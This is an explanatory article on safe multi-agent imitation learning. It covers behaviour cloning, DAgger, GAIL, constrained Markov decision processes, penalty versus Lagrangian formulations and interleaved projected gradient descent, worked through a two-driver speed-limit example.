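# Safe multi-agent imitation learning: learning from several human experts under safety constraints

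## What does it mean to imitate several experts safely?

Imitation learning trains a machine-learning system to perform a task by copying recorded examples of it. It is common in robotics and self-driving research because showing a machine how to merge into traffic is easier than writing a formula for good merging. In safe multi-agent imitation learning, the examples come from several people, who will not all do the task the same way, and the trained system must stay within a safety limit, which copying alone does not guarantee.

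### A car that learns from other people's driving

In *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated car to imitate several human drivers, using 45 minutes of recorded traffic from each of two Californian highways. Ten times a second, the car receives 51 numbers, including its speed, its distance from the lane centre and its distances to the vehicles around it, and outputs an acceleration and a turn rate.

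The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule that turns the 51 numbers into the two. It gives the probability of action $a$ when the car is in state $s$. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions that an expert took in them. An expert is anyone or anything that supplies demonstrations, regardless of skill, so a driver who was tailgating on Interstate 80 during the recording counts as an expert.

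Kuefler and colleagues pooled all the drivers and treated the pool as one expert. Their policy allows for people acting differently in the same traffic scene by outputting a bell curve over accelerations and turn rates, from which the simulated car's action is drawn at random. The study had several human experts, but it had no explicit safety constraint and did not measure how much the drivers disagreed.

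The plainest way to get a policy out of such recordings is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning with the state as the input and the expert's action as the label. For $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, and writing $\pi(s)$ for the single action that the policy outputs in state $s$, training minimises an imitation loss such as

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 ,$$

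which is half the average squared gap between what the policy would do and what the driver did. Cloning needs nothing except the file of recordings: no simulator, and no driver on call to answer questions.

### How small errors grow

However, this loss measures the policy only in states the drivers visited. Once the car drives itself, its own actions decide which states come next. It steers slightly wrong and ends up a little closer to the edge of the road than any driver in the recordings. It has few or no examples from there, so its next action is worse, and eventually it leaves the road. Researchers call this compounding error.

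*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound. If a cloned policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over a task of $T$ steps in the states it reaches by itself. The $T$ is squared because, in the worst case, a single mistake ruins every step after it: there are $T$ chances to make the first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ steps. For example, suppose a driving policy makes ten decisions a second with an error rate of one in a thousand. Over ten seconds, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average if mistakes were isolated, but about 5 if each one ruined every later step. Over a minute, the averages would be 0.6 and roughly 150.

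The quadratic growth depends heavily on the assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it is partly an artefact of the loss function. Suppose training uses the logarithmic loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action), the expert is deterministic, and one fixed policy is used at all time steps. Then the number of demonstrations required grows only linearly with the length of the task. If the expert acts at random, the quadratic growth can return unless a single bad action is easy to recover from. This matters for the car because the recorded action depends on who was driving, so a pool of drivers looks like a random expert even if each driver is perfectly consistent.

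In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks with continuous actions in which a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in operation exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This happens even though the system, left alone, damps out disturbances. The result does not apply to policies that commit to several actions at a time (action chunking), or to cloning from expert data with enough variation. The constructions are worst cases and do not predict how every robot will behave. Foster and colleagues trained a simulated walker, also with continuous actions, and its shortfall against the expert did not grow with the length of the task.

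Ross and colleagues' own answer was to change where the labels come from. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), runs in a loop:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and go back to step 2.

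The dataset gradually fills with the situations that the learner reaches, including those caused by its own mistakes. The bound on extra cost drops from $T^2\varepsilon$ to roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows linearly with $T$. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

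DAgger was tested on a racing game whose track floats in space, so bad steering makes the kart fall. The test had no explicit safety constraint, and only one human supplied the steering, so there was no disagreement between experts. More laps of demonstration did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all alike and none contained a recovery. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds.

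This works well in a video game, but on a real road a half-trained policy has to get into bad states so that somebody can label them, which conflicts with the goal of safety. DAgger can give the expert control for a fraction of the time, which reduces the problem in the early rounds. The original algorithm also assumes a single expert, so it has no rule for choosing whose label to use when there are several drivers.

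### Matching where the expert goes

Another approach drops the step-by-step comparison and looks at where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\; a_t = a),$$

in words, how often the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. A car that keeps drifting to the verge has a lot of its occupancy measure on the verge, however well it imitates the drivers in the middle of the lane. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the fact that each policy has exactly one occupancy measure and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Matching the expert's occupancy measure perfectly is therefore the same thing as recovering the expert's policy.

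Nobody can match it exactly from a finite file, since almost every pair of state and action in a large environment is missing from the recordings and an exact match would forbid all of them. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL after the paper's title, uses a softer comparison. A second network, the critic (they call it a discriminator), looks at a pair and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that it came from the learner and not from the expert. Training alternates between improving the critic and improving the policy against it:

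$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \sum_{s,a} \Big( \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\log D(s,a) + \rho_E(s,a)\,\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) \Big),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure. (The full version also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness.) When even the best possible critic can do no better than guess, the two occupancy measures are the same.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were trained programs rather than humans, and the experiments included no safety constraint and no disagreement between experts. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while GAIL matched the expert at every dataset size tested. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed less data than GAIL. GAIL doesn't need to query the expert, but it does need a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as it took to train the experts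 from a reward signal.

On the highway data, Kuefler and colleagues found that cloning stayed closest to the real drivers for about the first two seconds. After that its errors accumulated, and of the learned policies only the GAIL ones stayed on the road for extended stretches. They still crashed sometimes, about as often as a hand-written controller that should never crash. Kuefler and colleagues suspect that the simulator caused these crashes, because its other cars mostly replay their recordings and cannot react properly. They may well be right, but nothing in the training limited collisions, so a low crash rate would have been a by-product of copying careful people.

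### Three meanings of "safe"

A limit on collisions has to be specified explicitly, usually in a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a reward to maximise. The constrained version adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$, assigned to unsafe states or actions, and a limit on that cost. In imitation learning, the imitation loss usually replaces the reward, and training has to weigh it against the safety cost.

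The limit can take several forms. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven, and papers that advertise a "safe" policy do not all mean the same one. Three cover most of what matters for imitation:

- A per-action constraint requires every action to lie in a set of safe actions for the current state.
- A budget constraint requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget $d$, that is, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)] \le d$.
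- A chance constraint requires the probability of any violation at all during an episode to stay below some small number.

Suppose the cost is 1 for every tenth of a second that the car spends across a solid line, with no discounting, and the budget is 1 per trip. A policy that crosses the line for a tenth of a second on every trip has an expected cost of 1, so it meets the budget constraint even though it violates the per-action constraint on every trip. It also fails any chance constraint that caps the probability of a violation below 100%.

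The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, as Wachi and colleagues note, so a budget of 0.01 crossings per trip guarantees that at most one trip in a hundred contains a crossing. If the budget is zero, the constraint becomes what Vouros (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning to behave via Imitation*, calls a hard constraint, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if they practically never occur. However, limiting the probability of a violation does not guarantee a low expected cost. A car that spends a full minute on the wrong side of the line on one trip in a hundred satisfies a 1% chance constraint but has an expected cost of 6.

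*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) uses a version of per-action safety in which an action is safe only if it leads to a state from which some further sequence of actions can keep the car within its limits indefinitely. A car heading towards a wall twenty metres away at 120 km/h has not hit anything yet, but it has no safe action left because an earlier action already broke the constraint.

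### Two meanings of "multi-agent"

"Multi-agent imitation learning" has two meanings. In the first, several people teach one policy. For example, many drivers supplied the data for Kuefler and colleagues' work, but only one car in the simulator was controlled by a learned policy. In the second, several learned policies act together, as in a simulation where every car on the road is a trained imitator. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) extends GAIL to that setting, and Vouros describes variants for teams that cooperate and for opponents in a zero-sum game. Searching for the phrase mostly turns up the second meaning, which is less relevant to a car with several teachers. Titles don't reliably show which meaning a paper uses. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), for example, is about how exploitable groups of learned agents are.

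"Multi-agent imitation learning" can mean learning from several teachers or training several learners, and the two problems overlap less than the shared name suggests. A policy that learns from several teachers needs a way to choose whom to copy when they disagree. When there are several learners, each one's actions change the situation the others face, even if all the demonstrations agree. The main subject here is several teachers and one policy.

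### Why copying is not enough

Faithfully imitating an expert reproduces the expert's mistakes. A policy's expected cost is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of its occupancy measure times the cost of the pair, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$, so a policy that matched its expert perfectly would have the same expected cost as the expert. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) assumes that the demonstrators respect the constraints, so a close enough copy nearly respects them too. Without that assumption, even a perfect copy can break the constraints. Suppose ten drivers contribute equal shares of the data and the budget is 1. Nine of them have an expected cost of 0.5 and the tenth has an expected cost of 8. The pool averages 1.25, so a perfect imitation of the pool exceeds the budget, although nine of the ten drivers stayed well within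 it.

Drivers can also act differently and both be safe. When a light turns amber, for example, one driver brakes while another accelerates and clears the junction in time. A policy cloned from both drivers with squared error outputs the average of their actions, so the car enters the junction at a speed that neither driver chose. Sampling a new action from the two drivers every tenth of a second is hardly better, because the car may alternate between braking and accelerating.

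Demonstrations also leave some states out. Kuefler and colleagues point out that driving datasets rarely show what people do once they are off the road or about to collide, so the learner has the fewest labels where it most needs them. Cao and Borrelli, whose demonstrations need not be safe, report that unconstrained imitation broke the limits in 15% of episodes on a racing task. Their study had an explicit constraint but did not include disagreement between drivers. Adding a safety constraint to the training does not fully fix the lack of demonstrations, because their analysis covers the states in the training data. They note that for the car to stay safe while driving, it must also start from a state where safety is still possible and take a safe action in every state it visits, and the model of its dynamics must be right.

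## How is imitation weighed against safety in the training objective?

Training adjusts a policy to minimize a single number, the objective. Imitation loss and safety loss are two numbers, so the designer has to decide how to combine them. A small driving problem is enough to compare the usual ways of doing this. Two experts drive the same stretch of road, one at 0.8 times the speed limit and the other at 1.4 times. The policy has to output one speed $u$, expressed as a multiple of the speed limit, so the limit is 1.

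### The weighted sum

The simplest objective adds everything up:

$$\min_\pi \; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\pi) + \lambda\, S(\pi).$$

Here $K$ is the number of experts, and $L_k(\pi)$ is the imitation loss averaged over expert $k$'s recorded state-action pairs. The expert weight $w_k$ is expert $k$'s share of the combined imitation loss, and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. $S(\pi)$ is the safety loss, which rises as the policy gets less safe. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how many units of imitation loss count as much as one unit of safety loss. When $\lambda = 0$, the policy is trained only to imitate.

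*A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) uses this form to train a simulated racing car. The imitation loss is the squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. The safety loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is a learned estimate of the probability that the action leaves the car in a state from which it can still reach its target without breaking a constraint. An action with $p = 0.99$ adds about $0.01\lambda$ to the objective, one with $p = 0.5$ adds $0.69\lambda$, and one with $p = 0.01$ adds $4.6\lambda$. Cao and colleagues describe this as learning from two experts, one for performance and one for safety, although the safety expert is a classifier that provides no demonstrations. The study had an explicit safety constraint, but its demonstrations came from a single control policy, so it involved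 no human experts and no disagreement between experts.

In the speed example, half the squared error and equal weights give

$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(u-0.8)^2+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(u-1.4)^2=\tfrac12(u-1.1)^2+0.045 .$$

Training on both drivers is therefore the same as training on one imaginary driver with a speed of 1.1. That is 10% over the limit, although one of the two real drivers was well under it. The leftover 0.045 is half the variance of the experts' speeds. It doesn't depend on $u$, so it has no effect on what the policy learns.

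### Where the expert weights come from

If the faster driver has weight $w$, the imaginary driver's speed is $0.8 + 0.6w$, which is over the limit whenever $w$ is more than a third. The expert weights therefore affect safety, but often nobody chooses them deliberately. A designer who pools all the recordings and samples pairs at random weights each source in proportion to its size, as Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024) point out for robot datasets in *Re-Mix*. The policy's target speed would be 1.28 if the faster driver supplied four fifths of the data, but only 0.92 if that driver supplied one fifth, in which case the limit would have no effect.

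Recording at a fixed rate gives the slower driver more weight. A logger that saves ten pairs a second saves 1.75 times as many from that driver over the same kilometre, because the driver takes 1.75 times as long to cover it. If both drivers cover equal distances, this lowers the target from 1.1 to about 1.02.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists three deliberate alternatives, which are to weight all sources equally, choose the weights by hand, or learn them from data. Large robot policies have usually relied on weights chosen by hand. Hejna and colleagues report that the RT-X team picked 12 datasets out of more than 60 and weighted them by intuition, while the developers of Octo and OpenVLA went by how interesting each dataset seemed. According to the survey, learned weights raised task success by about 38 percentage points over size-proportional weights and 32 over the hand-picked RT-X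 weights.

One way to learn weights is to put most of the weight on whichever expert the policy currently imitates worst. In the speed example, this leads to $u = 1.1$, where the two losses are equal, however much data each driver supplied. But this method can also give an expert more influence just for being hard to predict. Suppose the slower driver is erratic, averaging 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.35. If nothing in the state predicts the variation, the loss on that driver cannot fall below about 0.06, and the speed at which the two losses are equal drops to about 1.0, closer to the erratic driver's average.

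To avoid this, Hejna and colleagues use the excess loss, which is the policy's loss minus that of a reference policy trained on the same data. The reference policy can't predict the erratic driver either, so the noise cancels out. In *ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026), leaving out the reference lowered the average success rate by 3.8% and the success rate on the worst source by 14.3%. In both studies, the sources were datasets from different robots and scenes rather than individual people, and neither objective included a safety constraint.

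Weights can also depend on each demonstrator's skill. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) object that standard methods treat all demonstrators alike and so learn the weaknesses of the poor ones. Their method estimates how expert each demonstrator is in each part of the environment while it learns the policy, and it beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. With weak demonstrators, *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) reports larger errors in estimated expertise as the number of demonstrators falls. Both methods estimate skill rather than safety, and the driver doing 1.4 may well be the more skilled one.

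Choosing safe weights can't reliably replace the safety loss, because weights that are safe on one road may be unsafe on another. A weight of one third on the faster driver gives a safe speed of exactly 1. But if the same two drivers choose 0.9 and 1.5 on the next road, the same weights give 1.1, which is too fast. *Physical AI* also notes that no weighting can make up for behaviour missing from the data.

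The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on whether the code sums or averages the experts' losses. If it sums them, ten experts produce an imitation term ten times as large as one expert does, so the same $\lambda$ gives safety a tenth of the relative weight. Adding demonstrators would then make the policy less safe, even if the new ones drove exactly like the others.

### A penalty that never quite enforces the limit

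A common safety loss is half the squared excess over the limit, which is zero for any legal speed. Leaving out the constant 0.045, the objective becomes

$$\tfrac12(u-1.1)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,\,u-1)^2 .$$

Above the limit, its slope is $(u-1.1)+\lambda(u-1)$, which is zero at

$$u=\frac{1.1+\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

This gives 1.05 for $\lambda = 1$, 1.01 for $\lambda = 9$ and 1.001 for $\lambda = 99$. The excess is $0.1/(1+\lambda)$, so it shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero.

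A small enough violation always lowers the total loss, because the squared penalty is flat at the limit while the imitation loss is still falling. With $\lambda = 99$, exceeding the limit by 0.0001 reduces the imitation loss by about 0.00001 and adds only about 0.0000005 in penalty.

Cao and Borrelli prove a general result that covers the speed example. Suppose the safe actions form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the safety loss is half the squared distance to that set. If the imitation loss has a non-zero slope at the best safe solution, then that solution does not minimise the weighted sum for any finite $\lambda$. Wherever training settles, the remaining distance to the safe set equals the size of the imitation loss's slope there divided by $\lambda$. In the example with $\lambda = 9$, the slope at 1.01 is 0.09, and dividing it by 9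 gives the 0.01 excess over the speed limit. The bias disappears only if the limit doesn't conflict with the demonstrations.

An excess of 0.001 would be negligible on a real road, and a designer can allow for a larger one by training against a stricter limit. With $\lambda = 9$ and a training limit of 0.98, the policy settles at 0.992. Cao and Borrelli left such a margin in a small planning problem, where a network plans 20 pushes on an object whose position and speed must each stay within 15 units of zero. They trained with bounds of 14. At $\lambda = 10$, 49% of runs still exceeded the true bounds, compared with 10% at $\lambda = 100$ and 1% at $\lambda = 1000$. The problem involved no experts, and a known cost function replaced the imitation loss.

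Going from 100 to 1000 also left the plans further from the best safe plan, because training had slowed down. A large $\lambda$ makes the objective very steep outside the safe set, and a step of ordinary size overshoots. At $u = 1.1$ with $\lambda = 99$, the slope is 9.9, so a gradient step of size 0.1 cuts the speed from 1.1 to 0.11. The car goes from speeding to nearly standing still in one update. Cao and Borrelli give a step size that is small enough to prevent such overshooting:

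$$\eta < \frac{2}{L_P+\lambda},$$

where $L_P$ is a bound on how sharply the imitation loss curves, equal to 1 for half the squared error. With $\lambda = 99$ the step has to be below 0.02. At all the states where the policy is already safe, each step then closes less than 2% of the gap to the experts' action, so imitation becomes slow everywhere for the sake of the few states where the limit matters.

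*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) handles the same problem by dividing the whole objective by $1+\lambda$. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as dividing the step size by $1+\lambda$, and it has the same drawback. When Cao and Borrelli reduced the step size this way in their racing experiment, the policy failed to learn to drive.

### A penalty that meets the limit exactly

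Replacing the squared excess with the excess itself removes the bias. The objective is now

$$\tfrac12(u-1.1)^2+\lambda\max(0,\,u-1),$$

and the penalty has a slope of $\lambda$ as soon as the speed goes over 1. At that point, going slightly faster saves imitation loss at a rate of 0.1. If $\lambda$ is below 0.1, speeding still pays, and the policy settles at $1.1-\lambda$. Once $\lambda$ is at least 0.1, it settles at exactly 1, and raising $\lambda$ further changes nothing. Penalties with this property are known as exact penalties.

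Some objectives penalise the cost as a whole rather than the part above the limit. In the example this means adding $\lambda u$, so that slowing down earns credit even below the limit. The three penalties lead to very different speeds:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Whole speed, $\lambda u$ | Squared excess, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\max(0,u-1)^2$ | Excess, $\lambda\max(0,u-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.095 | 1.05 |
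| 0.1 | 1 | 1.091 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.077 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1.001 | 1 |

Penalising the excess speed works at every value of $\lambda$ from 0.1 upwards. Penalising the whole speed works at one value, and penalising the square of the excess works at none.

The kink at the limit makes the exact penalty awkward to train with. With $\lambda = 5$ and a step size of 0.1, a policy just above the limit drops by about 0.49 in one step. It then climbs back in steps that shrink from about 0.06 to about 0.01 near the limit, and eventually overshoots again. It settles only if the step size decreases over time. A smaller $\lambda$ would make these swings smaller, but choosing one safely requires knowing the threshold for $\lambda$, which is 0.1 here and would be unknown in advance in a real problem.

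In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that this kind of guesswork is a good reason to stop using fixed penalty weights for non-negotiable requirements. Their objection covers penalties on the whole cost, but not penalties on violations alone. In one of their tests, a classifier had to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave averages between roughly 50% and 54%, the six largest gave 75% or more, and none gave 70%. They concede that a finer search may well find a weight that works. The test did not involve imitation or disagreement between experts.

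A weight that works on one task may not suit another. For each of five simulated environments, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the largest tested weight that kept average reward above 75% of its unpenalised level. That weight was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

### Stating the limit and letting training find the weight

The constrained form leaves the penalty weight out altogether:

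$$\min_\pi\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)\le d .$$

$C(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total safety cost and $d$ is the budget. In the example, the cost is the speed itself and the budget is 1. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) motivates this form with a human driver who sometimes exceeds the speed limit. The designer now states the limit in the units of whatever it restricts. I find the point about accountability the strongest part of Ramirez and colleagues' case.

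 Raising $d$ openly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering $\lambda$ relaxes it just as much and can pass for routine tuning.

The safety limit can also come from an expert. In *DexDICE*, Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) assume that one set of demonstrations is safe but possibly slow and that another performs well but may be unsafe. The policy matches the high-performing expert as closely as it can while using only state-action pairs that the safe expert also uses. The safe expert gets no share $w_k$ of the loss, because pooling the two sets would blur which demonstrations are evidence of safety. If the cautious driver's speeds ranged from 0.7 to 1 and the fast driver's from 0.9 to 1.6, the policy would drive at 0.9 to 1, however often the cautious driver drove at 0.7. The method needs some overlap of this kind, which two drivers who always drive at exactly 0.8 and 1.4 don't have.

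Gradient descent can't use the constrained form directly, so the usual approach is to turn it into a Lagrangian:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k L_k(\pi)+\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big).$$

This looks like the weighted sum again, but $\lambda$ is now a Lagrange multiplier, and training adjusts it. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and a larger $\lambda$ makes the total as large as one likes, so no over-budget policy can be the minimum. If the policy is under budget, the best $\lambda$ is zero and only imitation counts. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

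$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(C(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\eta_\lambda$ is the multiplier's step size. In the speed example, the best response to a given $\lambda$ is $u = 1.1-\lambda$. Starting from zero with $\eta_\lambda = 0.5$, the first rounds go like this:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Speed $u$ | Excess | New $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
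| 2 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 1.025 | 0.025 | 0.0875 |
| 4 | 0.0875 | 1.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.09375 |

The excess halves each round, and $\lambda$ approaches 0.1, the threshold of the exact penalty, without anyone having to guess that value. However, the policies exceed the speed limit until training has converged.

The multiplier's step size still needs care. With $\eta_\lambda = 2.5$, the multiplier jumps from 0 to 0.25, the speed drops to 0.85, the multiplier falls back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever. The average speed of 0.975 is within the limit, but half the policies drive at 1.1, which is above it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the best multiplier for a fixed policy, which is zero just under the budget and the largest allowed value just over it. Gradual updates avoid that jump but can oscillate as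 the policy and the multiplier react to each other. Papadopoulos and Vouros also warn that the result depends on the multiplier's starting value.

Even so, the step size is easier to choose than a fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 values as multiplier step sizes on the classification test where the same values had all missed the target as fixed weights, and 15 reached it. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow enough before training ended. A badly chosen step size mostly wastes time, rather than producing a policy for a different limit as a badly chosen fixed weight does.

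### What the multiplier tells a designer

The final value of the multiplier is the rate at which the imitation loss falls as the limit is loosened. With a limit of $d$ up to 1.1, the best policy drives at $d$, and its imitation loss is $\tfrac12(1.1-d)^2+0.045$. At $d = 1$, this loss falls at a rate of 0.1 as the limit rises, which equals the multiplier. Loosening the limit from 1 to 1.01 should therefore reduce the imitation loss by about $0.1\times0.01 = 0.001$, and the exact reduction is 0.00095.

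A multiplier of zero means that loosening the limit slightly would not improve imitation, usually because the experts' average is already within the limit. A large multiplier means that the demonstrations conflict with the limit, and the expert weights may contribute to this. With the same drivers and road, giving the faster driver a weight of 0.8 would raise the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.28.

The estimate is accurate only for small changes. Extrapolating to a limit of 1.5 would predict a 0.05 reduction in the loss, but removing the limit entirely reduces it by only 0.005. The other 0.045 of the total loss comes from disagreement between the two experts, which no speed limit affects. A designer who blames the safety constraint for the high imitation loss would be wrong about roughly nine tenths of it here.

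The multiplier also depends on the units of the cost. If the limit is 100 km/h and the cost is measured in km/h, the multiplier becomes 0.001, although the driving has not changed. The multiplier measures only how much loosening the limit would reduce imitation loss, not how many people a looser limit would hurt.

What the multiplier measures depends on how the problem is set up. Papadopoulos and Vouros maximise a task reward plus a bonus for randomness, while constraining the policy to stay close to the expert. Their multiplier therefore measures how much this total could increase if the policy were allowed to stray slightly further from the demonstrations. It does not measure the gain from relaxing a safety limit, even though the paper is about safe policies.

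### Where convexity comes in

A fixed weight works in the speed example because the problem is convex. The legal speeds form an interval, and the imitation loss is bowl-shaped. More generally, Ramirez and colleagues state that if the loss and the cost are both convex functions on a convex set of choices, and a Lagrange multiplier exists, then the constrained optimum also minimises the weighted sum with that multiplier as its fixed weight.

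Their counterexample minimises $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$. The best allowed choice is $x = \pi/6$, with a loss of 0.87. The weighted sum $\cos x+\lambda\sin x$ is concave for every $\lambda$, so its minimum is always at one of the two ends, and no fixed weight produces $\pi/6$. With $\lambda$ below 1 the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit, and with $\lambda$ above 1 it is at 0, where the loss is largest. Plain multiplier updates don't converge on this problem, but Ramirez and colleagues found that damped updates reached the right answer at every limit they tested.

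Another option is a policy that picks one of the two ends at random, with equal probability. Its average cost is 0.5, which meets the budget, and its average loss is 0.5, well below 0.87. On half of its runs, however, the cost is twice the budget, so this is a solution only if the designer requires safety on average rather than on every run.

Mixtures of this kind make the problem convex when the unknown is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair. The expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, and as Papadopoulos and Vouros recall, a set of linear conditions defines which occupancy measures are possible, so the whole problem is convex if the imitation loss is convex. Seo and colleagues work with occupancy measures for this reason, and prove that, under a technical condition, the optimal value is the same whether one solves for the policy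 or the multiplier first.

Neural networks break the convexity again, because training changes the network's parameters rather than the occupancy measure or the actions directly. For example, suppose the smallest possible two-layer network outputs the speed $u=\theta_1\theta_2$. The parameters $(4,\,0.1)$ and $(0.1,\,4)$ both give a speed of 0.4, but their midpoint, $(2.05,\,2.05)$, gives 4.2, more than four times the limit. The parameters that produce legal speeds therefore don't form a convex set, even though the legal speeds are still an interval.

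In this toy network the damage is limited, since the network can output any speed and the best speed is the same as before. Gradient descent can still get stuck at $\theta_1=\theta_2=0$, where the slope is zero and the car never moves. Cao and Borrelli point out that in larger networks many states share the same parameters, so correcting an unsafe action in one state also changes the actions in others. Andrews and colleagues assume convexity over policies for their theory and acknowledge that it generally fails in the parameters. They report that the theory's conclusions were still informative in a toy driving experiment with a neural network, which is encouraging but far from a guarantee.

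## Which training procedure enforces the constraint best?

The most direct comparison is a simulated racing test by Cao and Borrelli. The best policies were trained on imitation and safety in separate steps, and they broke the limits in 1.0% of episodes, compared with 5.8% for the best fixed penalty weight. However, most of the gain seems to come from data the car collected during training, so the gain may not carry over to training on a fixed set of recordings.

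### Four procedures

All four procedures use demonstrations and a safety filter, a program that takes a proposed action and returns the nearest action it judges safe.

With a fixed penalty weight, each training step reduces the weighted sum from the previous section. The safety loss is half the squared distance between the network's actions and the filter's outputs.

Dual ascent takes the same step and then raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the distance that remains. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this update to integral control, because it responds to the sum of past errors. After a long period over budget, the sum is large and keeps pushing the policy towards caution for a while after the cost has come back down. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two standard additions. A term proportional to the current violation damps the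 swings, and a term that follows the trend in the cost responds before the policy crosses the limit. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that giving each state its own multiplier makes the swings worse, partly because the network that supplies the multipliers spreads high penalties from a hazard to nearby safe states.

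Cloning filtered demonstrations needs no $\lambda$. The designer passes every expert action through the filter, replaces each unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and trains on the result with ordinary behaviour cloning.

Cao and Borrelli's procedure, interleaved projected gradient descent, takes one step towards the expert and then several steps towards safety. In the racing test it ran like this:

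```
for epoch t = 0, 1, 2, ..., 299:
    drive the car, and ask the expert for an action in each state it reaches
    add the states and the expert's actions to the dataset
    k = log2(t + 2), rounded down
    for each batch of data:
        take one gradient step that reduces the imitation loss
        repeat k times:
            for each state in a small safety batch:
                proposed = the network's current action
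                target   = the safe action nearest to proposed
            take one gradient step that moves the network's actions
                towards their targets
```

The finished controller is the network alone. The filter only supplies training targets and never takes over the car, so the network cannot learn to depend on it. That dependence can develop when a network is trained behind an active filter. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026), a simulated drone trained this way hit a wall once the filter was bypassed.

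The number of safety steps $k$ grows from one at the start to eight by epoch 254. In the speed example, the demonstrations pull the policy towards 1.1 and the limit is 1. Suppose each imitation step closes a tenth of the gap to 1.1 and each safety step halves the excess over 1. With one safety step per round, the excess settles at about 0.009. With three it settles at 0.0014, and with seven at 0.00008. Any fixed number of safety steps leaves a small excess, but the excess shrinks geometrically as the number grows, so increasing the number slowly is enough to remove it in the long run.

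### Why the targets are recomputed

A version that needs less computation calculates the targets once after each imitation step and keeps them fixed during the safety steps. It can get stuck because one set of parameters controls the actions in every state.

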